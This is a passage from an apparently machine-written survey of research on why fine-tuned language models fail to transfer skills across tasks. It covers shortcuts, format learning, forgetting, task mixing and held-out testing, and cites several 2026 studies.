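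The judge read transcripts from mathematics, science, coding or cybersecurity tasks. In the coding and cybersecurity tasks, models mostly worked as agents with tools. Transcripts from those two fields predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did, but mathematics and science transcripts were poor predictors of coding and cybersecurity ability. The average squared error in predicting coding ability was 18 times as large with mathematics transcripts as with coding transcripts, and 11 times as large with science transcripts. For cybersecurity, the errors were about four times as large. None of these predictions was significantly better than assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

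This asymmetry concerns what a judge can learn from a transcript. It doesn't show that training on agent tasks improves mathematics but not the other way round, because the researchers trained no models on either. An agent's transcript may contain more information about the model, such as how it uses its tools. Mathematics and science transcripts were also weaker evidence about their own fields, where the judge's improvement over the simple assumption wasn't statistically significant.

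The method failed badly when developers changed how they trained models. When the judge used models from late 2024 for comparison, it greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models from early 2025. Its average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind. Hiding the written reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37. A pattern that holds across earlier models can therefore break when a new kind of training changes how models reach their answers. Training on a particular benchmark might likewise break its correlation with other benchmarks.

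## Finding the cause of failed transfer and training to avoid it

When training raises a model's score on the source task but not on a target, the cause isn't clear from the scores alone. The experiments described so far suggest five causes, which need different remedies. For example, more varied data may remove a shortcut, but it won't help if the scoring program can't parse the model's answers. The table assumes that training directly on the target raises the model's score on it, since otherwise the target couldn't be used to detect transfer from any other task.

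| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a shortcut | It scores well on the source without information the task should require, and much worse on a new dataset for the same task | Remove the picture or passage; test on pairs of items that differ only in what decides the answer |
| The model learned an output format | Its largest gains are on tasks where the starting model scored below guessing, or many of its answers on the target are unreadable | Score the same outputs with a program that accepts any clear answer; train a control model on the same format without the skill |
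| The model lost other skills | Scores fall on tasks that the starting model did well, including ones unrelated to the source | Test copies saved during training on unrelated tasks; repeat the training with a lower learning rate |
| The model learned the skill but doesn't use it on the target | It solves source problems by one method and attempts target problems by another | Read and classify the reasoning on both; instruct the model to use the first method |
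| The target needs a different skill | It uses a suitable method on the target but fails at a step the source never required | Test that step separately; supply its result and see whether the model can finish |

Format errors are the easiest cause to check, and they can look like any of the others, so a tester should usually start by reading some outputs. The length limit on answers also matters. *GlyphBench* (2026), which tests whether training on games helps with other reasoning, gives the starting model and the trained model the same problems with limits of 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. If the trained model leads only at the shortest limit, it may have learned to finish sooner rather than to reason better. The test counts unreadable answers as failures, which is fair from a user's point of view, but a tester looking for the cause should also count them separately.

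When a model scores lower on other tasks after fine-tuning, it can be hard to tell whether it has lost a skill or changed how it answers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the American bar exam, and tested nine other abilities before and after. Most of the losses were on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as code and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. Asking the same questions in both forms would help test this explanation.

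### A skill that the model learned but did not use

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that makes a model's method easy to see. The model receives an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output. One function gives the difference between each digit and the next, comparing the last digit with the first, so "20", "31" and "42" are all correct inputs for the output "22". A model can work backwards from the code, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration.

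Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 18 functions of this kind, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required. On six new functions with outputs of the same length, the model scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. The researchers then made the problems harder by asking for more answers, lengthening the outputs, or both. In the largest change, they used functions whose input and output differ in length.

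The score stayed above 80% when only the number of answers went up, but fell to 6.0% on the length-changing functions, where the model used derivation in only 48% of its responses. In most failures, the model kept guessing in a loop until it reached the output limit.

The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with exactly one answer. In one, the function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. With these problems in the training data, the model went back to deriving its answers, even though they were no closer to the test, which still asked for several answers.

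| Length-changing functions | Trained on many-answer problems only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, main run | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Accuracy, average of three runs | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Responses that used derivation, main run | 48.0% | 91.6% |

Both models scored about 91% to 92% on the familiar kind of problem, so that score alone gave no reason to prefer either.

#### Why one-answer problems helped

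The reward depended almost entirely on the final answers, so RL reinforced lucky guesses as well as answers the model had derived. For the output "22" in the example above, 16 of the 100 two-digit inputs are correct, so a random guess succeeds about one time in six. If only one input is correct, a guess succeeds one time in 100, or one time in a million with six-digit inputs. Nearly all the rewards on one-answer problems therefore go to answers the model derived.

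Pang and Wang express the difference as the amount of information a model needs to find a correct answer:

bits needed = log₂(possible inputs ÷ correct inputs)

This gives 2.6 bits for the many-answer example and 6.6 for a one-answer function with two digits. Deriving the answer gains more bits per step than guessing, because working out one digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining strings, while a failed guess rules out only one.

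They also show how a reward for the final answer can favour good steps. Let p be the chance that the model will eventually succeed from a given point in its reasoning. Then

credit for a step = p after the step − p before the step

and the credits over a whole attempt add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. On average, RL strengthens each step in proportion to its credit. This holds for any task with a reward only at the end, so it doesn't prove that one-answer problems favour derivation more. Two further experiments support that part of the argument. The share of derivation also rose when the researchers shortened the output limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens, and when they added conditions that ruled out some of the digits. Both changes make guessing less likely to pay off.

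#### How much the change of method explains

The model with mixed training used derivation in almost all its responses but still failed on about three quarters of the hardest test, so part of the original failure must have another cause. If every correct answer came from derivation, the first model succeeded in about one derivation out of eight, and the second in more than one out of four. At the first model's success rate, the second model's accuracy would have been about 11% instead of 25%. The one-answer problems probably also gave the second model useful practice in carrying out derivations.

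When three quarters of the training problems had one answer, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than the model trained on the equal mixture. In a sample of responses, it made execution errors such as faulty arithmetic 32.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the equal mixture, and it gave too few answers 11.7% of the time. Adding practice in an unused skill can therefore leave the model with too little practice in another skill that the target needs.

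Pang and Wang also tested simpler explanations. Adding more many-answer functions didn't help, so the number of different functions wasn't the reason. The one-answer problems weren't consistently harder either, judging by the rewards during training. A second set of functions gave the same pattern.

The main weakness is that the results come from one model, which the researchers chose because it could learn the task but still had room to fail. They ruled out Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 27.1% on familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B, which reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. The experiment shows that a model can have a suitable method and not use it, but it doesn't show how common this is.

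### From puzzles to mathematics

A model can also lose part of a useful method during training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 on four kinds of logic puzzle, first with SFT on correct solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning model and then with RL, and tested it on mathematics. Neither stage included mathematics problems, although the model had learned mathematics earlier.

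To see what changed, they divided the written reasoning into short pieces and trained a classifier to sort them into nine kinds, such as planning, calculating and checking. The two most relevant are hypothesising, where the model tries out a tentative claim, and backtracking, where it rejects a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. The table gives results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

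| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) | Hypotheses per response | Backtracks per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SFT, then RL with a bonus for unusual answers | 3.2 | 36 | about 1.2 | about 0.4 |

SFT on puzzles also made the model check its work more often on mathematics, from 0.1 times per response to 4.0. Ordinary RL then increased calculation and checking, and the longest unbroken run of these steps doubled on average. But it cut hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually recognised the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives seldom increased its reward. On a hard mathematics problem, however, the first approach is more likely to be wrong.

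#### Rewarding unusual correct answers

The bonus went only to correct solutions. The researchers measured how improbable each solution's 100 most surprising tokens were according to the model as it stood after SFT. They then compared this surprise with that of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle:

bonus = 0.1 × (surprise − average surprise) ÷ standard deviation of the surprise

The bonus could range only from −0.2 to 0.2, so a correct but ordinary solution lost a little reward. Backtracking returned to the level it had after SFT, and hypothesising returned to about 60% of its own level after SFT.

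The rise from 16 to 36 problems solved over the whole procedure is too large to be due to chance, but the effect of the bonus is less certain. The two RL models solved the same 20 problems, and the model with the bonus solved another 16, while the one without it solved another 9. Compared problem by problem, the bonus model has an advantage of 7 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Maniparambil and colleagues also report the bonus model's results from the training step where it did best on mathematics, which may overstate its performance.

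Backtracking doesn't explain most of the extra successes either. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, 24 of its attempts succeeded, but only 3 of those 24 contained the sequences of steps the researchers regard as recovery from a wrong approach. These sequences were rarer in failed attempts (8 of 488), so they may have helped in a few cases.

On the 2025 AIME contest, SFT raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 34.0% to 73.1%, and RL added at most another 4 points. A stronger model wrote the puzzle solutions used for SFT, so the trained model may have learned its teacher's habit of reasoning at length, which solutions in many other subjects could also have taught. Training a control model on the same teacher's answers to non-puzzle questions would show how much the puzzles contributed.

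The bonus also made the model worse at Bridges, a training puzzle where the player connects islands. The model with the bonus solved 46.0%, compared with 79.5% for the model with ordinary RL. The bonus model did better on two of the other three training puzzles. A user who asks for a single answer to an olympiad problem would hardly notice the difference between the models, since even the best one solved only 3.2% of these problems on one attempt.

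### Data with wider coverage

Training on more varied material should make shortcuts less useful and give the model practice in more skills. To test this fairly, researchers need to vary the coverage of the data while keeping the amount the same.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, tried this with language models of about 0.6 billion weights, trained from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens. One model received broad data throughout. For the first half of training, a second model received only a tenth of the material, repeated ten times. For a third, they had a language model rewrite the first-half material in simpler words and convert the code to JavaScript. All three received the same broad data in the second half. They used the narrowed data as a substitute for benchmark-like data, but it contained no collection of benchmark questions.

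The researchers conclude that broad data leads to better generalisation, but for these models they report only statistics of the weights and no scores on tasks. Their main measure is the share of weight matrices whose internal structure falls in a range that earlier work associates with good training. At the end of training, this share was highest with repeated data, at 81.3%, compared with 78.6% with broad data and 77.2% with simplified data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule, with the same broad data, lowered it to 61.2%, a much larger drop than the one from simplifying the data. A developer therefore can't tell from this experiment which data would give better performance.

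Zou and colleagues do report scores for a different change, removing repeated instructions from the training examples of a model that handles pictures and text. Average scores rose in four of five groups of tests, by up to 10.8 points. But nearly all of the 10.8-point gain came from one keyword-finding test, where the score rose from 17.9% to 59.0%. The examples kept their content, so this also didn't test wider coverage.

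*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained on 20,000 problems. For the first copy, every problem involved writing a program from examples of inputs and outputs. The second trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

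The copy with varied training did better on mathematics, which neither copy had practised. On programming problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better with ten, a small disadvantage for someone who wants the first program to work. Varied training also requires a developer to build and check four sources of problems instead of one.

Variety itself may not have caused the gain in mathematics. Predicting a program's output requires careful calculation, so it may prepare a model for mathematics better than writing programs does. Training a copy on 20,000 problems of each of the other kinds would separate the two explanations. More data of the same kind seems to be a poor substitute for variety, though. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, results hardly improved.

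### Mixing tasks and choosing among them

A developer who trains on several fields has to decide how much of each to include. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train separate models on each of six fields: mathematics, programming, logic, simulating programs, reading tables and science. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Training on an even mixture of all six produced higher scores in every field than training on any single field. However, each field had 1,000 problems, so the mixture apparently had six times as many, and the extra training may explain part of its advantage.

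The researchers then built a program that chooses the next field during training. It uses each field's gradient, the direction in which a training step on that field would change the model's weights. After a small step on field A, the expected error on field B is approximately

error on B after the step ≈ error on B before − step size × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step should help both fields. The program averages this similarity over the other fields and combines it with a measure of how much the model is currently learning from the field:

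priority = 0.2 × current learning + 0.8 × similarity to the other fields

The program predicts transfer from gradients rather than measuring it with test scores. Ge and colleagues found a similar measure moderately useful for predicting transfer between visual tasks.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 33.9% with this method, compared with 31.8% for the even mixture and 32.1% for a method based only on current learning. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights averaged 31.3%, 29.2% and 28.5%, in the same order. The extra calculations added less than 1% to the training time. About two fifths of the gain over the even mixture on Qwen came from one set of logic puzzles, on which the even mixture's results varied widely between runs.

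All six test fields were also training fields, so the results are evidence that the method divides training time well among known fields, but not that it improves performance in an unfamiliar one. A researcher could test that by leaving one field out of training and checking whether the method still beats an even mixture on that field.

Mathematics was among the fields whose gradients agreed least with those of the others. But in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training on mathematics carried over best, so developers should test their own model before relying on either ranking. Yang and colleagues suggest that their starting models had already been trained on so much mathematics that further training sharpened a narrow skill.

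An even mixture is a sensible default when the developer doesn't know which fields help each other. It also avoids some of the forgetting that training on one field after another can cause, as in the earlier RL experiments with mathematics and science. The main drawback is that the model gets less practice on each field for the same amount of computation.

### Keeping earlier skills

In the mathematics experiments, RL usually damaged other skills less than SFT on another model's solutions did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. But training settings also affect the results, so a comparison is unfair if one method's settings are badly chosen.

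Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of the model that can see the example solution guides it token by token. They tried many learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each change) with both methods. In one comparison on tool use, a gentler setting scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on earlier abilities.

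Choosing settings by the new task alone was therefore risky. On chemistry, the SFT settings chosen this way gained 2.2 points more than settings chosen by both the new task and earlier abilities, but lost 7.1 points more on those earlier abilities. With settings chosen by both, SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 on earlier abilities. Self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2.

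On the bar exam, self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, improved scores more than SFT did. With a loss of at most 3 points allowed on earlier abilities, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. The results still show that SFT needn't cause severe forgetting.

A model that learns from its own answers must generate text throughout training, which takes more computation than copying fixed solutions. With ordinary RL, the model must also succeed sometimes. The starting model in the puzzle experiment solved none of the puzzles, so Maniparambil and colleagues had to begin with SFT.

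Another way to keep earlier skills is to mix pre-training data into fine-tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting, even at a high learning rate. It can't remove forgetting completely, because a model of a given size can store only a limited amount. Developers who start from someone else's model may also lack its original training data.

Training that preserves old skills does not necessarily teach transferable ones. A very low learning rate, for example, preserves old skills because the model hardly learns anything new. When the aim is to correct a fault in behaviour, the content of the examples may also matter. In Anthropic's experiments, training on answers that discussed values worked better than training on answers that only showed good behaviour.

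### Testing on held-out targets during training

A developer can catch failed transfer early by testing saved copies of the model on tasks outside the training data. These tests seem hard to replace. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how the error on the new task fell, but neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

The testing doesn't have to cover everything. Three tests, chosen using the chemistry runs, covered general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For tool use and the bar exam, these three led to the same choice of settings as all nine groups of tests. A search procedure that started with small batches needed to try only 4 combinations of settings instead of 21, although on the bar exam its choice was 2.7 points worse on the combined measure of gain and retention.

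These tests measured earlier abilities. To test whether a new skill carries over, the developer also needs target tasks that require it, such as the length-changing functions for a model that learns to invert strings.

A model's score on a target is weaker evidence if the developer used that score to choose the model. If a developer tests 20 saved copies and keeps the best, some of its lead will be luck, and the choice will favour whatever raises scores on that particular target. The developer should divide the targets into two groups, one for making decisions during training and one to use only at the end. This requires more test material, which can be scarce. The tool-use task had only 97 test examples, so Joshi and colleagues used the same ones to choose settings and to report results.

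### Where narrow training is the right choice

Narrow training is often best when the developer knows exactly what work the model will do and can test it on samples of that work. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, training on the most helpful other environment improved performance in the shopping environment only about a third as much as training on the shopping environment itself, so someone who needs only a shopping agent has little reason to rely on transfer.

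Forgetting also matters less if the developer keeps the starting model and uses the fine-tuned copy for a single job. But someone then has to maintain a separate copy for each job and send each request to the right one. If the job changes, the fine-tuned copy may need retraining, so the developer should keep testing it on recent examples.

Narrow practice can also be useful within broader training. If a model chooses a suitable method but makes arithmetic mistakes, practice in arithmetic addresses the problem more directly than training on reasoning problems from another field. The model that inverted strings needed narrow practice as well as the right method.

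Safety tests are an exception, even when the developer knows the scenarios in advance, because training on those scenarios can remove the failures the test is meant to detect. The developer then needs a different test to find out whether the model has improved.
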